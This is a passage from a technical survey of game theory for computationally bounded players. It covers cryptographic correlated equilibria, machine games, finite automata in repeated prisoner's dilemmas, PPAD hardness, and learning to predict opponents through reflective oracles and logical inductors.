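| **First dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one player dares and the other gives way. In the third, each dares half the time and earns 2.5 on average. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which the players don't both dare, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to give way knows the other is equally likely to give way or dare, so obeying and daring both earn 2.5 on average. A player told to dare knows the other will give way, and earns 5. Neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 3⅓ on average.

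Two players with unlimited computing power can't get this much just by talking beforehand. Dodis and colleagues cite a proof by Barany that such talk yields only weighted averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs, and the highest of these averages that gives both players the same payoff is 3 each.

With encryption, the two players can select a pair of moves just by exchanging messages. One player, the Preparer, shuffles the list of three pairs, encrypts each entry and sends the list to the other player, the Chooser. The Chooser picks a pair it can't read, re-encrypts the Preparer's move so that the Preparer can't tell which pair it came from, and sends it back. The Preparer decrypts this move and then reveals the Chooser's moves in their shuffled order, so that the Chooser can look up its move from the pair it picked. Each player must also prove that it followed the steps. A player that catches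 the other cheating dares, which limits the cheater's payoff to at most 1.

A Chooser that could break the encryption would always pick the pair in which it dares and the Preparer gives way, and would earn 5 instead of 3⅓. The strategies are therefore in equilibrium only among players who can't break it. Dodis and colleagues add to the game a security parameter $k$, which sets, for instance, the length of the encryption keys. A pair of strategies is a computational Nash equilibrium if both run in time polynomial in $k$ and neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. If secure two-party protocols exist, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the game with messages has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

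| | Computational Nash equilibrium | Kosoy's bounded Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Players' time** | Any polynomial in $k$ | Time indices up to $t_\varphi(k)$, which outgrows every quasi-polynomial bound |
| **Rivals** | Any polynomial-time strategy | Strategies with the smaller resource function $\varphi^{1-\epsilon}$ and random advice |
| **Possible gain** | Negligible | At most of order $\varphi(k)^{-c}$ |
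| **What $k$ changes** | The cryptography, while the payoffs stay fixed | The inputs, and through them the payoffs |
| **Unproven assumption** | Secure two-party protocols exist | None |

The error rates differ greatly. A typical negligible function, $2^{-k}$, is below $10^{-38}$ at $k = 128$. If $\varphi(k) = \log\log k$, then $\varphi(k)^{-1/2}$ is still 0.5 for inputs of 65,536 bits. Kosoy's rivals are also weaker than the players they replace, whereas a cryptographic rival may run longer than the strategy it replaces, as long as its running time is polynomial.

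Dodis and colleagues can guarantee more because they solve an easier problem. They start from a correlated equilibrium of a fixed game, which anyone can compute in advance, and a protocol gives both players their actions, so neither has to predict the other. Kosoy's existence theorem, by contrast, covers every distributional game, including those whose payoffs no player can compute.

### Paying for computation

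Under a limit on running time, computation below the limit doesn't affect a player's payoff. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) instead reduce the payoff according to the computation a player uses. In their opening example, a player receives a random odd number of $n$ bits and guesses whether it is prime. A correct guess earns \$2, a wrong one loses \$1,000, and declining to guess earns \$1. In classical game theory, the best strategy is to work out the answer for every $n$, but for large enough $n$ the computation costs more than the extra dollar earned by guessing correctly.

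In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine. The machine reads the player's private information, called the player's type, and some coin flips, then outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, which may represent running time, memory or program length. A player's utility depends on everyone's types, actions and complexity numbers. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with machines as the strategies.

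Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that 1 is subtracted from a player's score if its machine always makes the same move, or 2 if its machine randomizes. If both players randomize uniformly, each averages $0 - 2 = -2$. A player who switches to always showing rock still averages 0 before the subtraction, but only 1 is subtracted, so it ends up with −1.

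By the same reasoning, no player randomizes in any equilibrium, because some fixed move always does at least as well as a mixture and takes less computation. Two fixed moves can't form an equilibrium either. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so at least one player would always want to switch.

Any extra penalty for randomizing, however small, rules out an exact equilibrium. If the penalty is 0.01, though, uniform randomizing is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium.

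Halpern and Pass also consider players whose payoffs are reduced by steps after the first 10,000, but not by earlier steps or by randomness. As with three-way ties among Kosoy's players, a machine that flips fair coins for a limited time can't play each of three moves with probability exactly 1/3. It could get exact thirds by flipping two coins, assigning three of the four results to the three moves, and starting again on the fourth, but there is always some chance that it will run past 10,000 steps and reduce its payoff. Playing a fixed move takes few enough steps to avoid this reduction, so again there is no equilibrium.

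An approximate equilibrium is easy to find, though. Suppose each machine stops after five failed attempts and shows rock. This happens on average once in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ games. An opponent that always shows paper therefore has an expected gain of 1/1,024 per game, so two such machines are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 0.001.

Halpern and Pass give two sets of conditions under which an exact equilibrium exists. Both require finitely many types and a computable game, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities and utilities to any precision.

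- Computation is free, and there is a limit on the length of each machine's output. The game then amounts to an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Its probabilities are solutions of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients, and a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg implies that some solution consists of computable numbers. A machine can draw actions with these probabilities by generating random binary digits until they determine the action.
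- Only randomizing is free. Each player picks at random from a finite set of deterministic machines and pays only for the one it runs. Nash's theorem applies to the game in which the machines themselves are the actions.

In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium returns if randomizing itself doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Each player picks one of three machines at random. Every machine reduces the player's payoff by 1, so the player gets −1 on average, the same as it would get from any one of them.

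Another of their examples resembles the hidden-bit game in that a pattern is safe because finding it would take too much computation. A tennis player serves left or right, and the receiver may try to guess which. The server stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no receiver can predict noticeably better than chance within a given time limit. If the penalty for guessing outweighs the gain from any tiny advantage over chance, the receiver does best not to guess, and the server has no reason to use better randomness.

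The framework is hard to test because the modeller can choose the cost function freely, and can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by assigning high enough costs to all the others. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching is costly. Their framework also doesn't count the computation players use to work out which machine is best. They defend this omission for players with enough experience of the game, but Kosoy's approach has the same gap because it doesn't count the computation used to prepare the advice.

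### Limited memory and cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Halpern and Pass use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and −3 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. When players with unlimited computation repeat this game a known number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is that both defect in every round. Both defect in the last round, so neither can lose later cooperation by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

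Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that limiting the complexity of strategies can change this. The strategies are finite automata, which Neyman defines in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* as machines with finitely many states. The current state determines the player's action, and the next state depends on the current state and the other players' actions. An automaton's size is its number of states.

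In a game of 100 rounds, tit for tat is an equilibrium between players limited to automata with 99 states, because they don't have enough memory to count to the last round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, which takes two states. Against it, each defection gains 2 immediately and loses 8 in the next round, so only a defection in the last round is worthwhile. But an automaton that cooperates for 99 rounds with a cooperating opponent and defects in round 100 needs 100 different states. If it repeated a state before defecting, it would keep cycling through the same cooperative states and never defect.

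Neyman's result also covers much larger automata, which have enough states to count the rounds. According to Halpern and Pass, players in these equilibria must remember a short history of random moves, which takes up many of their states. They object that such strategies are too complicated to explain why people cooperate.

Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a general theorem about two-player games of $N$ rounds. The size limits on both players' automata must be at least $N$, and at least one limit must be polynomial or subexponential in $N$. As $N$ grows, the set of equilibrium payoffs per round then approaches the set of all feasible payoffs that give each player at least the payoff its opponent can hold it to. This set includes the payoffs from both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so limited memory makes cooperation a possible equilibrium outcome but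 not the predicted one.

Halpern and Pass obtain cooperation by subtracting a small amount from a player's payoff for using memory. Their players observe the opponent's last move at the start of each round, so tit for tat needs no memory, but defecting in the last round requires counting the rounds. If each round's payoff is worth 0.9 times the previous one's, the extra payoff of 2 from defecting in round 100 is worth about 0.00005. Tit for tat is an equilibrium if the amount subtracted for using memory is larger than that.

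A preference for using less memory can also prevent cooperation. In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied players who each choose a machine to play the game forever. Each player maximizes average payoff and, among the machines that achieve the maximum, prefers the one with the fewest states. If each player's machine must be optimal at every stage of the game, cooperation can't be the outcome.

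When two players both use tit for tat, for example, neither needs the state that punishes defection. Either could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and get the same average payoff, but that machine is easy to exploit. Rubinstein's players are penalized for the memory they need to threaten punishment, whereas Halpern and Pass's are penalized only for the memory they need to defect in the last round.

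### Opponents that are hard to answer

In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) replaced finite automata with Turing machines that have limited time or memory. They showed that finding a best response to a polynomial-time strategy can be much harder than running the strategy. Deciding whether some response to such a strategy earns at least a given total is NP-complete.

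Their proof builds an opponent from the problem of finding values for $n$ variables that make a logical formula true. The opponent treats the player's first $n$ moves as these values. From then on, it cooperates if they make the formula true and defects otherwise. With 100 variables, there are $2^{100}$ possible openings, and only those that make the formula true lead to cooperation.

Once someone has found a good opening, any player can store and use it, so the only difficulty is finding it, as with advice. When memory is limited instead of time, even carrying out a best response can be hard. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, some strategies have no best response whose size is within a constant factor of their own.

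Chen and colleagues also compared the equilibria of infinitely repeated games under two different time limits, each applied to both players. If one limit is sufficiently longer than the other, some equilibria exist only under the longer limit and others only under the shorter one.

An equilibrium that holds under the longer time limit but not the shorter one can be built from a strategy that poses hard questions, treats the opponent's moves in certain rounds as answers, and checks them later. It defects forever after a wrong answer. Players with the longer limit can answer every question, but no strategy within the shorter limit is a best response. For an equilibrium that holds only under the shorter limit, the strategy lets the opponent choose in the first round between the hard questions and an easier task with a lower payoff. Players who can't answer the questions do best by choosing the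 easier task, but players with more time would switch to the questions.

Always choosing 0 in the hidden-bit game is an equilibrium of this second kind, because it stops being an equilibrium once a player can compute the bit. Chen and colleagues leave open how tight the limits must be to sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

In all these definitions, the players already have their equilibrium strategies. Finding those strategies can be hard, even for a single computer that knows every payoff.

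The standard measure of this difficulty is a class of problems called PPAD, whose central problem is EndOfALine. The problem describes a network of arrows between all strings of $m$ bits, in which each string has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. Two circuits compute each string's next and previous strings. The all-zeros string has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. That line must end because there are finitely many strings, and the task is to find its end or an end of some other line. Following the arrows could take nearly $2^m$ steps.

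PPAD contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can translate into EndOfALine, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if EndOfALine also translates into it. Aviad Rubinstein (2016) explains in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that the usual methods for proving hardness don't work for these problems, because a solution always exists.

In two-player games with $n$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if ε only has to shrink like one over a polynomial in $n$, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) concludes that no algorithm can find such an equilibrium in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ unless all of PPAD is solvable in polynomial time.

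A fixed error, such as 0.1, is easier. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every such game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. A list of length

$$k \ge \frac{12 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. To see why, take any exact equilibrium and draw $k$ actions at random from each player's mixed strategy. By the usual bounds on sampling error, there is a positive probability that the average payoff of every action against the opponent's list is close to its payoff against the original strategy. Some pair of lists must therefore work.

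An algorithm can check every pair of lists. Each check is easy because it only compares the players' payoffs with those of single actions. For a fixed ε, the search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is quasi-polynomial. Lipton and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of players. The search is still far from practical, because with a million actions and an error of 0.1, each list has 16,579 entries and each player has more than $10^{36{,}000}$ possible lists.

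Aviad Rubinstein proved that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD holds. This hypothesis is that solving EndOfALine takes time roughly exponential in the size of its circuits. If it holds, then for some fixed ε above zero, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that tends to zero.

His proof turns EndOfALine into the problem of finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function $f$, and then into a game. One player's mixed strategy encodes a point $a$ and the other's a point $b$. The first player earns more the closer $a$ is to $b$, and the second earns more the closer $b$ is to $f(a)$. In equilibrium $a = b = f(a)$, so $a$ is a fixed point of $f$.

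Leaving out lower-order terms, a problem of size 400 becomes a game with $N = 2^{20}$ (about a million) actions per player. If solving the original problem takes $2^{400}$ steps, so does finding the equilibrium, and $2^{400} = N^{\log N}$.

Nobody has proved the hypothesis, which is stronger than the claim that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms. Rubinstein thinks it is unlikely to be refuted soon, because exponential lower bounds are known for algorithms that can only query the circuits and can't examine how they work. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* mentions similar bounds but considers the case for the hypothesis far from clear. The lower bound also concerns the hardest games, and games that arise in practice may be easier.

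### Christiano's question

In his comment on *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, Christiano pointed out that no polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria in general, even for games that look simple. He asked what we should expect extremely rational players to do in such games. He thought Kosoy's approach might give some kind of answer, but he expected play to approach equilibrium only once the players' computing resources were exponential in the size of the game.

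Kosoy replied that her setting doesn't bear directly on this question. Finding an equilibrium is hard when there are many actions, but she keeps the number of actions constant, and the difficulty in her setting comes from how the payoffs depend on the input. She added that the dependence on the size of the game is less than exponential, citing the algorithm of Lipton and colleagues.

Her reply correctly describes what her theorems cover. Anyone who knew the payoffs of a two-by-two game could solve it in a few lines. In the hidden-bit game, the hard part is finding out which of two easy games the players are in.

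Her guarantees don't carry over to games with many actions. If the actions were all the strings of $k$ bits, the player would have to make $2^k$ forecasts before choosing. A maximizer's error bound, which is proportional to the number of actions, would soon exceed the range of payoffs as $k$ grew.

If instead the number of actions grew only polynomially and the input listed all the payoffs, Kosoy's players could run the search of Lipton and colleagues themselves, because they have more than quasi-polynomial time at their largest time indices. If they all went through the lists in the same order, they would find the same approximate equilibrium. But this relies on the players having a lot of time, and Christiano's question is about players who don't.

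Advice doesn't resolve this either. A pair of short lists takes only polylogarithmically many bits, and players who received it could play an approximate equilibrium almost immediately. This is somewhat longer than the logarithmic advice Kosoy allows, but the larger problem is finding the lists. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is true, no polynomial-time procedure can find them for every game.

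Players limited to polynomial time can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations and always take the same action. According to *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023), a simple method called multiplicative weights update finds an approximate equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time. It repeatedly raises the probabilities of actions that have done well. However, a player may gain by disobeying a recommendation after hearing it. Players who predicted each other well would notice this, so we can't use a coarse correlated equilibrium to determine what they would do.

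## Learning to predict the other players

So far the players have received their means of prediction in advance, as a shared oracle or as matching advice. They might instead learn to predict one another by playing the same game many times. They wouldn't have to begin at an equilibrium, and Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason why players with private beliefs should. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose opponent has usually played rock might naturally play paper rather than mix all three moves equally. Can such players still end up at an equilibrium?

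### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In an infinitely repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round and see all past moves. A strategy specifies the probability of each possible next action after every possible history. A payoff in round $t$ counts $\delta^{t-1}$ times as much as one in the first round, where the discount factor $\delta$ is below 1. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies, and updates it by Bayes's rule. The player's own strategy is a best response to that belief.

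Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if the players' beliefs about one another's strategies are compatible with the strategies they actually choose, the players learn to predict future play accurately, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs are compatible if they never give probability zero to a set of futures that has a positive probability of happening. The simplest way to ensure this is a grain of truth, which means that each player's belief gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using.

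Suppose a player in matching pennies thinks the opponent either always shows heads, always shows tails, or flips a fair coin, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If the opponent always shows heads, one round raises the probability of "always heads" to 2/3, and five rounds raise it to 32/33. If the opponent flips a coin, the player learns to give heads a probability of 1/2 but still cannot predict each flip.

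A small grain of truth is enough because it limits the total forecast error. If a belief gives the true strategy probability $w$, it gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. The expected sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true probabilities and the forecasts, over all rounds, is therefore at most $\log(1/w)$. For $w = 2^{-20}$ this bound is 20 bits. Each round in which the forecast for one of two actions is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.029 bits, so the expected number of such rounds in the whole infinite game is less than 700.

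Players who forecast accurately and best respond are almost in equilibrium, but they can still be wrong about what others would do after histories that never occur. A player may avoid a profitable move because it fears a punishment that wouldn't come. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing an equilibrium with approximately the same path of play, in which opponents react as the player expects. The path of play therefore approaches equilibrium, though the full strategies may not.

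### A small class that works

The theorem leaves open where suitable beliefs come from. A player's best response depends on its belief, and the other players' beliefs have to include that best response. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. A class containing only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution, since the players then have nothing to learn.

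Wyeth and colleagues describe a less trivial example from Kalai and Lehrer's work, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with "grim trigger" strategies. The strategy $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$, or until anyone defects if that happens earlier, and then defects forever. The class contains $g_t$ for every $t$, and $g_\infty$, which never defects first.

In the earlier game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose a player is nearly certain that the opponent will first defect in round 20. Defecting in round 19 earns 5 instead of 3 and changes nothing afterwards, since both would defect from round 20 anyway. Compared with that, defecting in round 18 gains 2 in that round but loses 8 in the next, so it isn't worthwhile unless the player discounts the future very heavily. The best response is therefore $g_{19}$,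 which belongs to the class. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too, and the class also contains that response.

Players have best responses within this class whatever probabilities they assign to its members. But the outcome depends on those probabilities. Optimistic players may cooperate forever, while players who expect an early defection defect early themselves. The class is also of little use in other games, because it is designed for one known game in which defecting is always the better action in a single round.

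### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimization

No forecasting rule works against every opponent. An opponent can go left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of at most one half, and go right otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Players can therefore learn to predict only some strategies. Nachbar asks whether there is a reasonable set of strategies that players can learn to predict and that also contains their best responses.

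He calls the strategies in such a set conventional, and requires the set to be neutral, so that the players haven't in effect agreed on an equilibrium before the game starts. A neutral set has five properties:

- It doesn't depend on the payoffs or the discount factor.
- It treats the players alike, and renaming a player's actions makes no difference.
- If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads.
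- Giving a player more actions doesn't remove strategies from that player's set.
- For every randomizing strategy, it contains a deterministic one that only ever picks actions the randomizing strategy might pick.

Nachbar's theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, then for any neutral set of conventional strategies, at least one player has no belief under which it could both learn to predict every conventional opponent and have a conventional best response.

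The same holds at every level of patience in games that meet an additional condition. Suppose that, for each action a player might take, the opponent gives the reply that makes the player regret it most. The player's payoff must then be lower than the amount it could get on average by responding well to whatever mixture the opponent used. In matching pennies the two amounts are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors also meets the condition, but the prisoner's dilemma is outside the theorem altogether because defecting is dominant. (The grim-trigger class isn't neutral either, since swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" produces strategies it doesn't contain.)

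In matching pennies, for any deterministic conventional strategy of the first player, neutrality ensures that the second player's set contains a strategy that runs the same program and shows the opposite side, so it wins every round. If the first player could learn to predict this opponent, it would eventually see that it was going to keep losing and would do better to change, so its original strategy was not a best response. Randomizing doesn't help, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that picks only actions the randomizing one might pick. By neutrality, the first player's set contains one of those deterministic strategies, which can't be a best response for the reason already given.

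Learning can fail when both players use the belief with three possibilities from the earlier example. After one round, the first player does best to keep showing whatever side the second player showed, and the second does best to keep showing the opposite of what the first showed. If both open with heads, the first player shows heads from then on and the second shows tails. The second player's opening heads rules out "always tails", and its next move rules out "always heads", so the first player concludes that its opponent is flipping a coin. It forecasts heads with probability one half forever, while the opponent shows tails every time and wins.

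A larger class doesn't solve this problem. Nachbar considers all strategies that a deterministic program can carry out. If a player's belief gives weight to all of them, no program can play even an approximate best response throughout the game. No program can list exactly the strategies that programs can carry out, so the belief itself is uncomputable. When programs may also flip coins, Nachbar proves the corresponding result for impatient players.

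He also derives a paradox for players who try not to be naive about each other. In a version of Chicken, both players do well if they choose different actions and badly if they choose the same one. Suppose a player requires its belief to let it learn to predict an opponent who uses the same strategy it does. If that strategy is deterministic, the two players would choose the same action in every round, and once the player learned to predict this, it would want to switch. So no strategy is a best response to such a belief. Since every belief has some best response, no belief meets the requirement.

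Nachbar claims only that caution doesn't guarantee successful learning. Players can still both predict and optimize if their beliefs depart from neutrality in the right way. But which departures work depends on the game, so the players would need to have partly coordinated before they started playing.

### Unknown payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed the restrictions on beliefs. Their players may use any learning rule, Bayesian or not, but don't know each other's exact payoffs. The assumptions are:

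- The underlying game has two players, finitely many actions and payoffs that sum to zero, and in all its Nash equilibria both players give every action positive probability.
- Before the first round, nature adds an independent random amount to each payoff. The amounts come from a continuous distribution on the interval from $-\lambda/2$ to $\lambda/2$, and they never change afterwards.
- Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
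- Both are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below 1, and learn only from the actions they observe.

If $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the squared error of the player's forecasts for the next round, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero, which allows for occasional mistakes.

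Players who care only about the current round are almost never willing to randomize. Suppose that after ten rounds the second player forecasts heads with probability 0.127. It is willing to randomize only if heads and tails have exactly equal value under this forecast, which requires its payoffs to satisfy a particular equation. There are finitely many ten-round histories, so there are finitely many possible forecasts at that point, and countably many such equations over the whole game. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy even one of these equations is zero. So both players always choose one side for certain. If both also predicted well, each would nearly know the other's choice, and one of them would want to switch.

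Patient players make the proof harder, because they might follow complicated conditional plans that are predictable without being random. Foster and Young first show that if both players predict well, neither can expect much more than zero from the rest of the game, because each can secure about zero by flipping a coin and their payoffs add up to about zero. A player that favoured one action too strongly would let the other win more than that, so both must randomize for many rounds in a row. This requires a player to be indifferent between repeating one action for all those rounds and repeating the other, which again happens for almost no payoffs.

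Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may see regularities that the players can't use. In fictitious play, each player predicts that the opponent will choose each action as often as it has so far, and plays a best response to that prediction. When the game is matching pennies, each player's long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, even though typically neither player randomizes.

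The frequencies of play can match an equilibrium even when the players never coordinate. In the left-right game, suppose the first player begins with a slight expectation that the second will go right, and the second with a slight expectation that the first will go left. The first goes right and the second goes left, so they miss each other. Each then switches, and they miss again. With suitable starting weights, this continues forever. Each goes left half the time, as in one of the game's equilibria, but they never meet. Nachbar finds it disturbing that fictitious players can fail to detect cycles in their play that are obvious to an analyst.

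### How a shared oracle provides the grain of truth

Wyeth and colleagues avoid both impossibility results by giving all players the same reflective oracle. Their class contains every strategy that a probabilistic program with this oracle can carry out. An ordinary program can't list all computable strategies, because it can't determine which programs always produce a move. The oracle assigns moves to runs that never finish, so every program defines a strategy, and a list of all programs is a list of all strategies in the class.

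The next step is a single strategy $\zeta$ that represents uncertainty about the whole class. In the simplest version, one gives the first program on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. After each history, $\zeta$ averages the programs' probabilities for the next move, with more weight on programs that have predicted the past moves well. For every strategy $\pi$ in the class there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

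$$\zeta(h) \ge c\,\pi(h)$$

for every sequence of moves $h$, where both sides are probabilities given what the player has observed. A player who expects the opponent to play $\zeta$ therefore has a grain of truth, whichever strategy in the class the opponent uses.

The mixture has to belong to the class too, or players couldn't compute with it. This is easy when the weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them. Wyeth and colleagues also allow weights that a program can only approximate from below, as with the priors based on program length that are common in algorithmic information theory. Updating then requires dividing by a total that the program can't calculate directly. They use a program that has access to its own code and queries the oracle for its own probabilities on the moves so far, as if the oracle had already completed the program. Because it queries the oracle instead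 of running itself, it avoids an infinite regress.

A best response to $\zeta$ is also in the class. Discounting makes distant rounds contribute little, so a program with the oracle can calculate the value of each action to any precision. But no finite precision can settle an exact tie, so the player compares the actions with a single call to the oracle, as in the one-shot game.

When all players best respond to the belief that each opponent plays $\zeta$, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Therefore, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1 there is a round after which the players act almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The stage game must be computable, and each player must know its own payoffs but need not know the others'. If players in matching pennies care mainly about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half the time. A Bayesian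 player never needs to randomize, and the randomness here comes from the oracle, as in the one-shot game.

The class violates Nachbar's requirement about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues consider a strategy that, in round $t$, uses the oracle to find what the $t$-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and in the corresponding round it picks an action that the contrary strategy never takes. So no deterministic strategy in the class always picks actions that the contrary strategy might take.

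This also shows where Nachbar's argument fails. An opponent can beat a deterministic strategy by running a copy of it and showing the opposite side. If the strategy takes its moves from random oracle answers, the copy gets fresh answers, so the opponent wins only half the time.

The result doesn't contradict Foster and Young either, because their theorem allows exceptions on a set of payoffs with probability zero. There are countably many computable payoffs, so a draw from a continuous distribution produces one with probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues add that the proof's central step fails in their setting, because the oracle's choices about unfinished programs affect the exact probabilities in $\zeta$ and can make two actions exactly equal in value.

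This solution depends heavily on the oracle, whose answers already take account of every program, including the opponents' programs, which contain the opponents' payoffs. Foster and Young's players can use only the moves they observe. The players' real advantage comes from the oracle rather than from having computable payoffs, since any list of real payoffs has computable payoffs arbitrarily close to it.

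### Thompson sampling in unknown games

A Bayesian player can also fail if it doesn't know the rules of the game, because it may consider exploration too dangerous and never discover its mistake. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an unlucky choice of prior can make Bayesian agents behave extremely badly. For games with unknown rules, Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which forces a player to act on different hypotheses from time to time.

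A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays the best strategy for that hypothesis. It keeps to that strategy until only a small share of the discounted future is left, then updates its beliefs and draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 0.1, each stint lasts 22 rounds. The sampler lowers this share towards zero over time, so the stints become long enough to discover benefits that come only after a long sequence of moves.

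Here a hypothesis describes the player's whole environment, which includes both the rules and the other players. The players don't need to know at first that there are others. The game may be a single long one that never returns to the same situation. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the players' strategies belong to the class they are learning about, and that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that a player's strategy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable.

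The comparison with a best response starts from the players' current situation, regardless of how they got there. Suppose an action permanently reduces all later rewards to zero. A Thompson sampler may try it while following a wrong hypothesis. Every strategy then earns zero, so whatever the sampler does is a best response. Leike's bound on the total reward that Thompson sampling loses therefore requires the further assumption that agents can recover from mistakes.

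The 2016 conference paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein already contained the result for unknown games. It suggested that reflective oracles could also satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, it did not prove this or explicitly construct the strategy class. It also wrongly claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian. The 2025 paper gives the class, the mixture and the proof for known repeated games.

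Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They argue that people should expect others to have roughly the same computing power as themselves, and that when bounded minds reason about each other, the reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, but that doesn't give separate players a reason to stop in the same way.

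### Learners that a computer can run

Without an oracle, a computable Bayesian can't give weight to every computable strategy, and it may leave out the one its opponent is using. A computable learner can instead try to do as well as every procedure in some simpler class. Kosoy's players likewise have a guarantee only against rivals with smaller budgets.

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), are learners of this kind. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this program shows heads in round 1,000", and keeps revising those probabilities. We can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true. No trader with a polynomial-time strategy may be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept failing to reflect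 a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could use the pattern to make unlimited profits.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct the prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Traders' orders depend on the prices, and the inductor searches for prices at which the orders can't earn noticeable profits. The orders must change continuously with the prices, for the same reason that reflective oracles must be able to randomize in ties. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

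Suppose two logical inductors play a game repeatedly, and each best responds to its forecast of the other's next move. Appel argued that if they are about equally strong, the frequencies of their joint moves approach correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. He adapted Foster and Vohra's argument about calibrated forecasts, which are forecasts whose probabilities match the actual frequencies.

In every round of the left-right game where the first player went left, left was the best response to its forecast. Expected payoff is linear in the forecast, so left is also the best response to the average forecast over those rounds. If the forecasts are calibrated on those rounds, this average equals the frequency with which the opponent went left. The player therefore couldn't have gained by going right in all those rounds instead. The same holds for each action of each player, which is the definition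 of a correlated equilibrium, with each player's own move as the recommendation.

Calibrated players can't keep missing each other as players using fictitious play do, because the second would go right in every round where the first goes left, and the first player's forecasts would have to reflect that. But both can go left in even rounds and right in odd ones, so that they go left together half the time and right together half the time. Independent mixed strategies can't produce these frequencies, so the average is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The players can coordinate like this because they see the same history and can work out the same mathematical facts.

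The argument needs care when a player's forecasts make two actions look almost equally good. A logical inductor's forecasts are calibrated on sets of rounds whose selection changes gradually with its prices, but near a tie a small change in prices can suddenly switch the best response. A stronger opponent that could compute which action the player would choose might exploit this, which is one reason to assume players of similar strength.

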